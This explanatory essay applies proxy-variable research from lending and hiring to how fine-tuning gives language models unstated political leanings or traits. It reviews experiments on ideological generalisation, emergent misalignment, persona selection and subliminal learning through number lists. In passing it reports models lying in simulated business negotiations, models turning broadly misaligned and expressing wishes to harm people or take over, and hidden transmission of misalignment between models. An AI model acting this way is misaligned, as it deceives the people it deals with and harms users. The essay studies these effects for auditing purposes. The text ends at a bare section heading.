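# Proxy variables and how language models acquire preferences that no training example states

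## Proxies in discrimination research and unstated preferences in language models

A proxy variable is a feature that carries information about another attribute and can stand in for it when that attribute is missing from the data. The term is most common in research on discrimination, where the missing attribute is a protected one, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not depend. Language models have a similar problem. A model can come out of training with an unstated preference, which is a political lean, taste or trait that no example in its training data expresses, because the data contains other features that go along with it. People who study lending and hiring have worked on proxies for well over a decade, and their methods are an obvious starting point for tracing an unstated preference back to the data.

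### Why deleting the attribute fails

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes the usual example, a bank whose system has no data on skin colour but uses postcodes. Suppose the bank deletes race from its records of past loans and trains a model on the rest to predict repayment. Training gives weight to any feature that predicts repayment, including postcode, which does so partly because it correlates with income and wealth. In a segregated city, postcode also correlates with race. Applicants from some neighbourhoods are now refused more often, and those applicants are disproportionately Black and Latino, even though the training data contained no racial labels.

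The legal scholar Hellman points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025) that if the bank also deletes postcode, the algorithm will use other traits that correlate with race, perhaps slightly less well. If the bank deletes those, the algorithm will use others.

Computer scientists call the bank's approach "fairness through unawareness". It fails because of redundant encoding, in which other features also contain information about an attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, lists redundant encoding in a "catalog of evils" and notes that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognised it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, dismisses unawareness as ineffective for the same reason. The objection still holds, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) repeats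 it with geographic location as the example.

The remaining columns of a dataset can hold nearly all the information in a deleted one, though the amount varies. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. They scored each classifier by its AUC, which for gender is the chance that it rates a randomly picked woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly picked man. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The AUC for gender was 0.93 in Adult, a widely used dataset of personal incomes, while the AUC for race was only 0.69 in Compas, a dataset on reoffending.

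Ceccon and colleagues also tested how a model uses that information by relabelling high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners, leaving the test data unchanged. The model predicted income without a gender column. With the original labels, it recognised high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. The gap grew to 21 points when a fifth of the high-earning women were relabelled, and to 55 when all of them were. The equivalent change for Black defendants in Compas made no significant difference to the gap, apparently because the proxies there were too weak for the model to separate the groups, so the false labels worsened its results for both. In Adult, the effect of the false labels shrank as they removed the features most correlated with gender, one after another. A model can therefore learn a bias in the labels against a group that the data doesn't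 record, provided other features identify the group clearly enough.

Those features can also do so in combination. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex ones, which are sets of features that reveal the attribute together. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives an extreme case. Let T be the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1, let X be an unrelated coin flip, also coded 0 or 1, and let P be 1 when T and X differ and 0 when they match. P alone doesn't help in guessing T, since P is 1 half the time whatever T is, but P and X together determine T exactly. In a more everyday example from Tschantz, the language a family speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are immigrants when one knows which country they live in. An auditor who checks features one at a time can miss either case.

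### What language models train on

In the 1980s, a British medical school received more applications than it could handle, so it developed a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years as training data. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. It had copied the pattern of past decisions by the school's selectors, who had apparently discriminated against the same groups.

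Language models also learn by copying patterns, and one kind of data they learn from is text to imitate. The model predicts the next word in a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and training adjusts it to make the word that actually came next more probable. Developers do this first with an enormous collection of documents. They may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of example answers. Suppose the people who write the cooking answers for a fine-tuning dataset mostly share a political outlook. None of the answers mentions politics, but their ingredients, jokes or phrasing may correlate with that outlook. It would take an experiment, not just a reading of the answers, to find out whether a model trained on them would pick up the outlook.

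Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. A feature that both answers share has little influence, however often it occurs, because training depends on the difference between them. If raters tend to pick the warmer answer, and the warmer answer also tends to be the one that agrees with the user, then the labels reward agreement along with warmth, even if no rater cared about agreement.

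In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Much of the training data is generated during the run, so an auditor may have no finished text to inspect beforehand. Any unstated preference would come from whatever correlates with high scores, and an auditor would need a log of the outputs and their scores to look for it.

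### Where the comparison with lending holds and where it breaks

The two problems have fairly similar structures. The unstated preference corresponds to the protected attribute, features of text (topic, vocabulary, tone, layout) to the applicant's features, and the model's answer to the loan decision. The postcode corresponds to a cue, meaning a feature of the training data, readable or not, that correlates with an unstated preference.

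The analogy with lending is inexact because an applicant has a race whether or not the bank records it, whereas a recipe has no politics. But the recipe's source, such as a writer, a rater or another model, may have a political lean that the dataset does not record. Strictly, the source's lean corresponds to the applicant's race, and the trained model's lean is closer to the racial disparity in the bank's approvals. The two leans should be kept separate because a model may fail to acquire its source's lean even when that lean is clear from the data.

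A bigger difference is that the lender's auditor knows what to look for. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists the forbidden grounds, among them race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. No statute lists the preferences a language model might pick up, yet the definitions of a proxy assume such a list. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. It treats background knowledge as a set of logical statements linking attributes to one another, and proves that if none of these statements includes the protected variable, there is no proxy variable. The theorem is nearly trivial, but it fits the audit of a language model closely, because no feature can count as a proxy until the auditor has a particular preference in mind.

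Discrimination research also has better labels than research on language models, although the difference is smaller than it first appears. A textbook audit of a lender starts from applicants whose race and sex are on file. In practice, as Sharma notes, lenders rarely observe those traits and usually estimate them, often from surnames and addresses. When nearly all the applicants in a group belong to one minority, the estimated share tends to fall towards the average for the whole population, so a strong proxy looks weaker than it is. Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold at which a feature counts as a proxy, which works because researchers can study how far off the estimates are. A paragraph of training text usually has no label for its writer's outlook, and there is usually no tested way to estimate one.

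Text also has far more possible features than a tabular dataset. An auditor can go through the few hundred columns that a credit dataset might have, but text has no columns until someone decides what to count, and the options are endless. Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing" even in ordinary datasets. There are so many ways to measure an association, and so many subgroups in which to measure it, that a determined auditor can call almost any feature a proxy, and some of the associations will be due to chance. The danger is surely worse with text. The outcome is harder to measure as well. A loan is either granted or refused, so an auditor can compare approval rates between groups, for instance by the four-fifths rule, but a free-text answer must first be scored.

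### Cues in the prompt and cues in the training data

Two similar-sounding questions about language models need different tests. The first is whether a model treats a user, or a person in a story, differently because of a cue in the prompt. The second is whether cues in the training data gave the model a preference that it shows to everyone.

Most language-model work that borrows from discrimination research is about prompts. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), for example, is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that signals a person's group through associated characteristics instead of naming it, much as a postcode can signal an applicant's group to a lender. On ambiguous questions, where the text does not settle the answer, all eight open-weight models in the study (models that anyone can download) showed more bias when the prompt only implied the group than when it named the group. The median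 difference in the bias score was 0.25. Larger models were not always less biased, since Llama-3.3-70B had the highest implicit score, 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the much smaller Mistral-7B. Three closed models scored almost the same either way.

A model could score perfectly on such a benchmark and still have an unstated preference. If it favours the same political party whoever is asking, comparing its answers across users will not reveal the slant, because every user gets the same one. The slant would show up in a comparison with another model, such as the same model before fine-tuning or a copy trained on data without the cue.

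Tschantz distinguishes two possible causes of unequal outcomes in ordinary classifiers, the finished model's use of a feature and the feature's presence in the training data. An experimenter can test the first by blanking out the feature in the inputs and running the same model again, and the second by removing the feature from the training data and training a new model. The second test takes little more computation than the first for a credit-scoring model but can take vastly more for a large language model. This is a large part of why the methods of discrimination research do not transfer directly to language models.

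### What counts as a proxy

Researchers do not agree on what makes a feature a proxy. Tschantz observes that calling zip code a proxy for race in lending reports an association, whereas saying that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race describes the model. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) bases its legal analysis on the same distinction, between proxy capacity (how well a feature allows one to recreate the attribute) and proxy use (whether the model's output depends on that feature). A photograph of a face has high proxy capacity for skin colour, but a face recognition system does not necessarily use that capacity to anyone's disadvantage.

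Counting every feature that can stand in for a protected attribute as a proxy is too broad. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle cell allele, used in a model that predicts who will get sickle cell anaemia. The test result correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race because the allele bears so directly on the disease. Some researchers therefore count a feature as a proxy only if the protected attribute is among its causes. This definition excludes some features that do seem to be proxies. For example, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both low medical costs and willingness to gather carts, but the low costs do not cause the willingness.

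The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define a proxy as a feature that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait, so that controlling for the trait would remove its predictive power. Hellman grants that this definition fits a life insurer whose algorithm uses a customer's membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. But it does not fit a bank that uses zip code to predict repayment. Zip code also tracks wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment within each racial group, and the definition therefore excludes the most famous example of a proxy. An account based on a history of discrimination, such as the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's, includes zip code but probably misses the Facebook group.

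If a proxy requires intent, neither case involves one, and US constitutional law leans towards requiring intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, at a time when 97.7 percent of veterans were men. The Court would treat the law as sex discrimination only if the legislature had passed it because of its effect on women. US credit regulation has since moved in the same direction. In its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, says that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning a large difference in outcomes between groups under a rule that does not mention the groups. Under the final rule, neutral criteria violate the regulation only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or disfavour people by a protected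 characteristic. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. By contrast, Weerts and colleagues find that direct discrimination in European Union law does not require intent. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing someone because of pregnancy is sex discrimination, since pregnancy and sex are inextricably linked.

Hellman thinks it is a mistake to search for the correct description of a proxy. The statistical, historical and intentional accounts all match how people use the word, and she sees no way to choose among them on that basis. She thinks people want to know whether a decision based on the feature should face the same scrutiny as one based on the protected trait. Answering that requires a theory of what discrimination is and why some traits are protected. Under her own theory, the answer depends on whether treating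 people differently by a trait tends to demean them. Attendance at Wellesley, a women's college, is then a proxy for sex, while zip code is harder to decide. Tschantz also declines to pick a definition, but for the more practical reason that a precise one would either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification.

The intent standard is nearly useless for language models because it would clear every preference acquired by accident, and those are the preferences in question here. Capacity and use are more helpful because an auditor can check whether a feature of the data tracks a preference, and whether training on that feature produces it, without first deciding whether the preference is wrong. Hellman's point still applies to what the auditor finds. If the recipes do turn out to carry a political lean, the correlation can't establish whether that is a reason to throw them out,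 because the answer depends on what is objectionable about a chatbot with political leanings.

The auditor first picks out the data most likely to carry an unstated preference, tests the trained model for such a preference, and searches the training data for features that correlate with it. The auditor then runs experiments to check whether those features cause the preference. It makes sense to try to predict such preferences before training, or to remove the features while keeping the data useful for its original purpose, only after these experiments.

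## Which data to suspect: ordinary topics that carry an attitude

A real experiment resembles the hypothetical cooking example in the previous section. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers about economics, music and workplace policy, then questioned it about crime, history, the environment and holidays. Its answers on those subjects mostly moved left or right along with the training data. The researchers call this ideological generalisation.

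### Writing the answers

The economics data began as 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. A script sent each question to one of Anthropic's Claude models, along with a description of two schools of economics. The right-leaning school emphasised government failures, efficiency and incentives, while the left-leaning school emphasised market failures, costs to third parties and the distribution of gains and losses. Claude wrote three answers in a single reply, one for each school and one in the style of a balanced textbook, and each answer went into a separate dataset. The three datasets therefore contain the same questions and differ mainly in stance. On the tax question, Claude argued against taxing capital and corporate profits in the right-leaning answer and for taxing capital gains, dividends and wealth transfers in the left-leaning one.

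The researchers told Claude to avoid political parties, politicians, partisan buzzwords, culture-war topics and moralising about fairness or freedom. All three answers had to read like dry academic economics and sound equally credible. The researchers then read every answer to check that it stayed on topic, was factually defensible and complied with moderation rules, and ran a keyword filter to catch stray topics. Every dataset also passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning data. The training examples contained only questions and answers, so GPT-4.1 was never trained on the descriptions of the two schools.

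The other datasets were smaller and less tightly controlled. One author wrote 100 short questions about musical taste in chats with Claude, a few at a time. Each has a right-coded answer (country, Johnny Cash) and a left-coded one (hip-hop, Janelle Monáe). Another set has 62 questions on business finance, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank. A third has 50 answers on human resources, written in the voice of a consultant. In one, the consultant warns that ordering everyone back to the office five days a week falls hardest on caregivers and disabled employees.

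These answers express an attitude only towards their own subject. An economist would soon recognize the school of thought behind the tax answers, but none of those answers mentions policing or race. The HR answers are closer to being openly political because some discuss pronouns and why women leave a company. That makes them a weaker example of an unstated preference, though probably a more realistic one of what a company would use for fine-tuning.

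### What GPT-4.1 did on other topics

Graham and colleagues define breadth as the range of unrelated categories in which a model's answers shift. A judge, also GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a given question, the shift is

shift = (mean score of the fine-tuned model's answers) − (mean score of the original model's answers),

with five answers from each model. The authors averaged the shifts within each category and counted the category if the average differed significantly from zero. A negative shift is a move to the right.

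| Training data | Examples | Mean shift, GPT-4.1 | Mean shift, Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 | −0.039 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 | +0.087 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | −0.05 | −0.060 |
| HR advice | 50 | +0.152 | +0.046 |

The balanced figure for GPT-4.1 comes from a separate average over ten political categories. On that average, the right-leaning economics data shifted the model by −0.20 and the left-leaning data by +0.20. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.58, so the right-leaning data moved it from somewhat left of the midpoint to somewhat right of it. Both models shifted significantly in all ten categories, and the right-leaning model shifted most on criminal justice (−0.32). On everyday questions about consumer preferences, the two models shifted by −0.18 and +0.16 respectively, compared with only −0.02 and +0.05 on control questions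 about things like jigsaw puzzles. The models also changed how often they chose left over right in the literal sense.

The judge and the model it scored were both GPT-4.1, which is an obvious weakness, so three other models rescored the answers. The pattern across categories was nearly identical, but the sizes of the shifts varied. Under GPT-4o, the right-leaning shift was −0.14 and the left-leaning one +0.24, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave −0.21 and +0.15. The data clearly moved the model in both directions, but which shift was larger depends on the judge.

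Tone also mattered. When Claude rewrote the economics answers in a chat assistant's conversational style but kept every argument, the average shifts shrank to −0.13 and +0.16. An auditor who extracted only the claims from a dataset would miss whatever the academic tone contributed.

To test whether the effect needed synthetic text, the authors also trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers published by think tanks, none of which a model had written or paraphrased. Material from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute moved the model by −0.07, and material from two left-leaning organisations moved it by +0.11. The effect therefore doesn't require synthetic text. But this data is openly political, and the left-leaning set covers guns and immigration, so it is weaker evidence of how far an attitude spreads to other topics.

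### The balanced control

The balanced economics set moved the model slightly to the right in all ten categories, though it should have had no effect on the model's politics. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics carries right-coded implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting point. Or textbook answers that weigh both sides may simply have pulled a left-leaning model towards the middle. The shift was close to zero when the balanced answers were conversational (−0.02) or dealt with practical finance (−0.01).

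The control, a model trained on balanced economics, matters more for the paper's most striking examples. The authors wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing ones, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 1 for extremity. On the right-wing prompts, the original model scored 0.09 and the model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28, but the control also scored 0.28. On the left-wing prompts, the scores were 0.11 for the original, 0.22 for balanced, 0.31 for right-leaning and 0.37 for left-leaning economics. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on academic economics of any leaning, perhaps because it makes the model less likely to decline such prompts. The left-trained model's alarming remark that "nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains" was a reply to a request for the best case for violent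 revolution. This explanation fits the music results less well, because training on right-coded music answers raised the right-wing score to 0.65, compared with 0.28 for left-coded ones.

The results on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, are weaker, and the right-leaning result is doubtful. Balanced economics data moved Gemma further right than right-leaning economics data did, and 100 accurate, plainly written answers about food safety moved it almost as far (−0.032). The right-leaning stance therefore appears to have added nothing to the effect of fine-tuning itself. However, when Gemma had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer, right-leaning data reduced the share of left-coded choices by 18 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for balanced data. The left-leaning economics result is more convincing because it sits well to the left of both the original model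 and the balanced control.

### Training compared with five examples in a prompt

A model can also imitate examples in its prompt without any training (few-shot prompting). Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from a training set and told it to continue with the same style and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random draws of examples. Amplification is the difference between the fine-tuned model's shift and the prompted model's shift.

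On new economics questions, the prompt was nearly as effective as training: the right-leaning data produced a shift of −0.21 in the prompt and −0.26 in training. On other subjects, the five right-leaning examples barely moved GPT-4.1, with average shifts per category between −0.08 and +0.07, whereas training moved every category at least 0.13 to the right. Left-leaning examples produced shifts of 0.13 to 0.19 on those subjects, close to the 0.17 to 0.25 from training. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, which may be why a few left-leaning examples were enough.

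The authors say that prompting a model shows which direction training will push it. Their figures support this for the left-leaning economics data, but hardly for the right-leaning data. Their results for a third set, snobbish answers about classical music, contradict it, since the prompted model moved left in nearly every category while the trained one moved slightly right on average. The section on prediction covers whether prompting can still serve as a low-effort forecast.

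Graham and colleagues chose their test categories by hand, so they could not detect a shift they had not thought of. This is the same problem as lacking a list of forbidden grounds, and a bigger set of political questions would not solve it. They also note that the judges have political leanings, that they tested only two ideological axes, and that they used only ordinary supervised fine-tuning on models that do not reason at length before answering. They do not know what causes the effect, and the one remedy they tried, mixing in generic data, weakened the shifts without removing them.

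### The same facts in a different voice

The second axis runs from science to pseudoscience, and it separates attitude from content more cleanly than the economics data does. Claude answered 100 questions about food safety twice, once in a plain scientific style and once in the voice of a wellness publication, with frequent references to purity and contamination. Both versions were accurate. The wellness version gives the correct temperatures for storing food but adds that an unbroken cold chain keeps food "wholesome".

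The models then answered 40 prompts in which users describe delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. A score of 1 means that the model fully pushes back. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, the model trained on the scientific answers 0.82, and the model trained on the wellness answers 0.58, even though a fact-checker would have approved every answer in the training set. When a user blamed a new 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the wellness model offered sympathy.

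The judge also rated the wellness model as more credulous on subjects as remote as architecture (+0.53). But ratings on the control questions also rose (+0.27), so the judge was probably reacting in part to the wellness voice itself. Right-leaning answers about business finance lowered the pushback score to 0.51, further than the wellness voice did, and nothing about corporate borrowing explains why.

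### Weak cues that add up

Liking Johnny Cash is poor evidence of a person's politics. Six models from six companies rated the music answers without seeing the labels, and they often scored individual answers as neutral. When they picked a side, they agreed with the authors' label 91 percent of the time. Each answer gives only a weak cue, but a hundred cues that point the same way can identify an outlook.

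The arithmetic is simple. Let A and B be two kinds of author, and suppose the answers are independent once the author is known. Then

odds of A over B after n answers = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where each r is how many times more likely an author of kind A is to give that answer than an author of kind B. If every r is 1.2, one answer hardly changes the odds. Ten answers multiply them by about 6, and a hundred by about 83 million. Real answers by one author are not independent, so the evidence accumulates more slowly, but the whole set can still be a complex proxy even if every example looks innocent.

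Language models can combine evidence in this way during training. Graham and colleagues credit Johannes Treutlein and colleagues' *Connecting the Dots* (2024) with showing that models infer structure that no single training document states. A model can sometimes also describe what it has learned. According to Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues reported in January 2025 that a model trained on insecure code could describe its own code as insecure.

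In December 2025, another group led by Betley trained a model to answer with outdated bird names (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*). The model began to behave as though it were living in the nineteenth century on other subjects too. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, a case also discussed in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). One outdated name could have come from an old field guide, but a long run of them makes a nineteenth-century author much more likely, even though no example gives a date.

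### Sports teams and politics

A model doesn't always act on what a set of cues identifies, as Terry's experiment seems to show. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on a single repeated question about its favourite sports team. One copy was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

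The models then rated their support for nine things, such as abortion, immigration and the Republican Party, from 0 to 9. The original model put more than 95 percent of its probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers more widely, and in much the same way. Neither had a clear partisan lean. They supported the Second Amendment more strongly than the original did, but they also supported abortion, and they often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original had answered 5.

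Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to state opinions, since every training example states one and the original model normally denies having any. They may also have become less coherent. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a score of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, it replied once that the score should have been 9, and another time that marriage equality is a basic human right. If most of the movement is noise of this kind, it is a side effect of training but not really a preference.

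Region and musical taste both correlate with politics in the United States, but the music answers come with reasons and a tone of voice, such as approval of "real songs" with clean lyrics, whereas Terry's answers are bare names. The models and tests also differ. No actual fan has 98 favourite teams, so the list may not resemble any particular kind of person. With only nine questions and one training run per region, chance could easily have affected the result. In the terms of the previous section, the teams had proxy capacity for politics, but Terry found no sign of proxy use.

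### Business training for Claude Opus 4.7

A case from a commercial model is more worrying than any of these experiments, but much less is known about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing, describes training for Claude Opus 4.7 that focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic then discovered that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

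The removal also weakened Opus 4.8's business skills. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated retail business run by the testing company Andon Labs, the model did not repeat its predecessor's misbehaviour, but it fell for scams more easily, negotiated worse deals and made less money. Anthropic is now working on training that would restore those skills without the dishonesty.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite this as a "business skill dataset" that looked like ordinary training data. Anthropic calls it "training" in a passage about the effects of different training environments, which suggests reinforcement learning. If so, an auditor reading the tasks beforehand might have found nothing wrong, because the dishonesty could have come from whatever tactics earned high scores. Anthropic does not say whether any of those tactics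 were dishonest, and it does not quantify how much this training contributed. Marks and colleagues mention that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had also lied in negotiations while running a simulated business, so the training given to Opus 4.7 may not be the only source.

Ye and colleagues have since shown that such data is easy to construct. Their search for ordinary-seeming datasets with unexpected effects produced 6,575 of them across eight target behaviours. Because the search was optimising for these effects, an auditor cannot use the total to estimate how often ordinary data has them by accident.

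### An inferred author or ordinary generalisation

Most attempts to explain these results start from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and they then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Harmless material can have a similar effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, including a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which an earlier experimenter had found to cause emergent misalignment.

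*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates the effect into eight behaviours and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behaviour seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an artefact of response length. Any explanation of the effect has to allow for incidental features of the data, such as length.

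Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose the persona selection model, in which a language model first learns to imitate a huge range of characters, real and fictional. Later training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Training on an example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give the example's answer to its prompt. Writing insecure code that nobody asked for suggests malice or incompetence, so a model trained to do it takes on other traits of malicious characters.

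The account predicts that training on insecure code should do less harm if the user's prompt explicitly asks for such code, because writing it then no longer reflects badly on the author. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way do not become broadly misaligned, although the code is the same. They also cite work that found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. They are nevertheless unsure how complete their account is.

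Li and colleagues think that talk of personas makes an ordinary process seem mysterious. In their view, a model changes most on prompts that resemble its training data, whatever it is learning. They ran the training data and test prompts through the original model, recorded its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), and measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning on harmful code or advice, the models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 (−1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose), compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

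That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory. Li and colleagues correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, and they reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. In three of the four datasets (all but the insecure code data), the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

They also changed the format of training data while keeping its content, turning medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. This is compatible with a persona account, because a bad value in a computer function suggests a different sort of author from bad advice given to a patient. The result only partly fits the distance account, because misalignment fell for every dataset, including insecure code recast as advice. Advice is closer in form to the test questions,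 so under the distance account that change should have made the effect stronger.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about an unstated preference. If the model infers an author, the preference should appear wherever that kind of author would differ from the original assistant, even on subjects far from the training data, and one could guess its direction by reading the data. If the preference spreads by resemblance, it should weaken as questions become less like the training data, and the format of the prompts should matter about as much as the opinions in the answers. One could then use a question's similarity to the training data to predict whether the model's answer will change, but this would be little help in predicting how.

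The experiments on political leanings do not settle the matter. A lean that spreads from country music to prejudice against minorities suggests that the model inferred an author. The classical music model suggests the same, since Graham and colleagues found it right-coded on taboo subjects but left-coded on the environment, as a contrarian professor might be. The sports result fits Li and colleagues' explanation better, because Terry's two datasets used the same question and form of answer, and the two models changed in the same way even though the datasets implied different kinds of fan. Li and colleagues tested only harmful answers, not political ones, so an obvious next step would be to measure the distance from Graham's economics questions to the questions about policing.

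Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, ran a broader test in which they raised 24 traits, one at a time, in three models and measured how the other traits changed. If training selects a humanlike character, traits that go together in people should rise together in the models, but the correlation was only 0.32. Training for cooperation even made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. The training method also mattered. When models were trained toward the same traits by imitating example answers and by reinforcement learning, the two patterns of side effects correlated at only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues take this as a challenge to the strong form of the persona account, since the same target trait should imply roughly the same character under either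 method.

They also found changes that occurred whichever trait they trained, which they call drift. Drift could explain why balanced economics made GPT-4.1 more extreme and why Terry's two models moved together. Neither the implied author nor the distance from the training data would account for drift. An auditor can still use both ideas to choose which datasets to investigate, by asking what sort of person would have written the answers and how closely the prompts resemble the questions users will ask. But a shift from the original model is not enough to show that the attitude in the data caused it. The auditor also needs to compare the model with one trained on the same questions with neutral answers in the same style.

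## Which data to suspect: numbers, rankings and scores that carry a teacher's preference

Unlike the tax answers in the previous section, some training data contains no readable sign of an attitude. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model can pick up another model's fondness for owls from lists of numbers. The model that generates, selects or scores the data is called the teacher, and the model that developers train on it is called the student. Subliminal learning happens when a teacher passes a trait to a student through data unrelated in meaning to that trait.

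Teachers of this sort are common. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that models now write synthetic training data, filter documents, label preferences and judge other models' outputs. An auditor therefore has to ask where a dataset came from as well as what is in it.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a system prompt (text that a developer puts in front of a conversation) telling it to love owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that broke a strict format, which left only lists such as "285, 574, 384". Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on these lists without the system prompt. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student whose teacher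 had no system prompt. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, report a 60 percent success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, they found that preferences for only 7 of 18 animals transferred.

A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed those with bad associations, such as 666. It did the same through written-out reasoning, even though they kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless.

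They then looked for the trait in the data. They read many examples by hand and found nothing, and language models that they prompted to classify the data could not detect the trait reliably. Putting the examples in a model's prompt did not reveal it either, whereas five economics answers in a prompt had been enough to change how GPT-4.1 answered new economics questions.

The lists also affect a student only if it is closely related to the teacher. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, states that the teacher and student must have base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched". Unlike postcodes, which are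 a proxy for race for any lender with enough data, the number lists act as a proxy for owls only in combination with a particular model.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are, provided that both started from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A simplified case shows why. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that made it love owls. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If training reduces the squared difference between them, one step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number, and

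(student's step) · δ = η δᵀJᵀJδ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The dot product of the student's step and δ, the change that made the teacher, is a square. It cannot be negative, so the step never points away from δ, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to δ, and the product is no longer a square.

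Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits even though its training included no pictures of digits and none of the outputs that represent them.

The theorem does not fully explain the owl experiment. It covers one small training step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues point out in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) that the effect is unsurprising when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token (a word or fragment of a word), but puzzling when the student sees only the tokens the teacher sampled. The theorem also does not strictly apply when the teacher's preference for owls comes from a system prompt, because the teacher then has the same weights as the student and δ is zero.

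### The log-linear account

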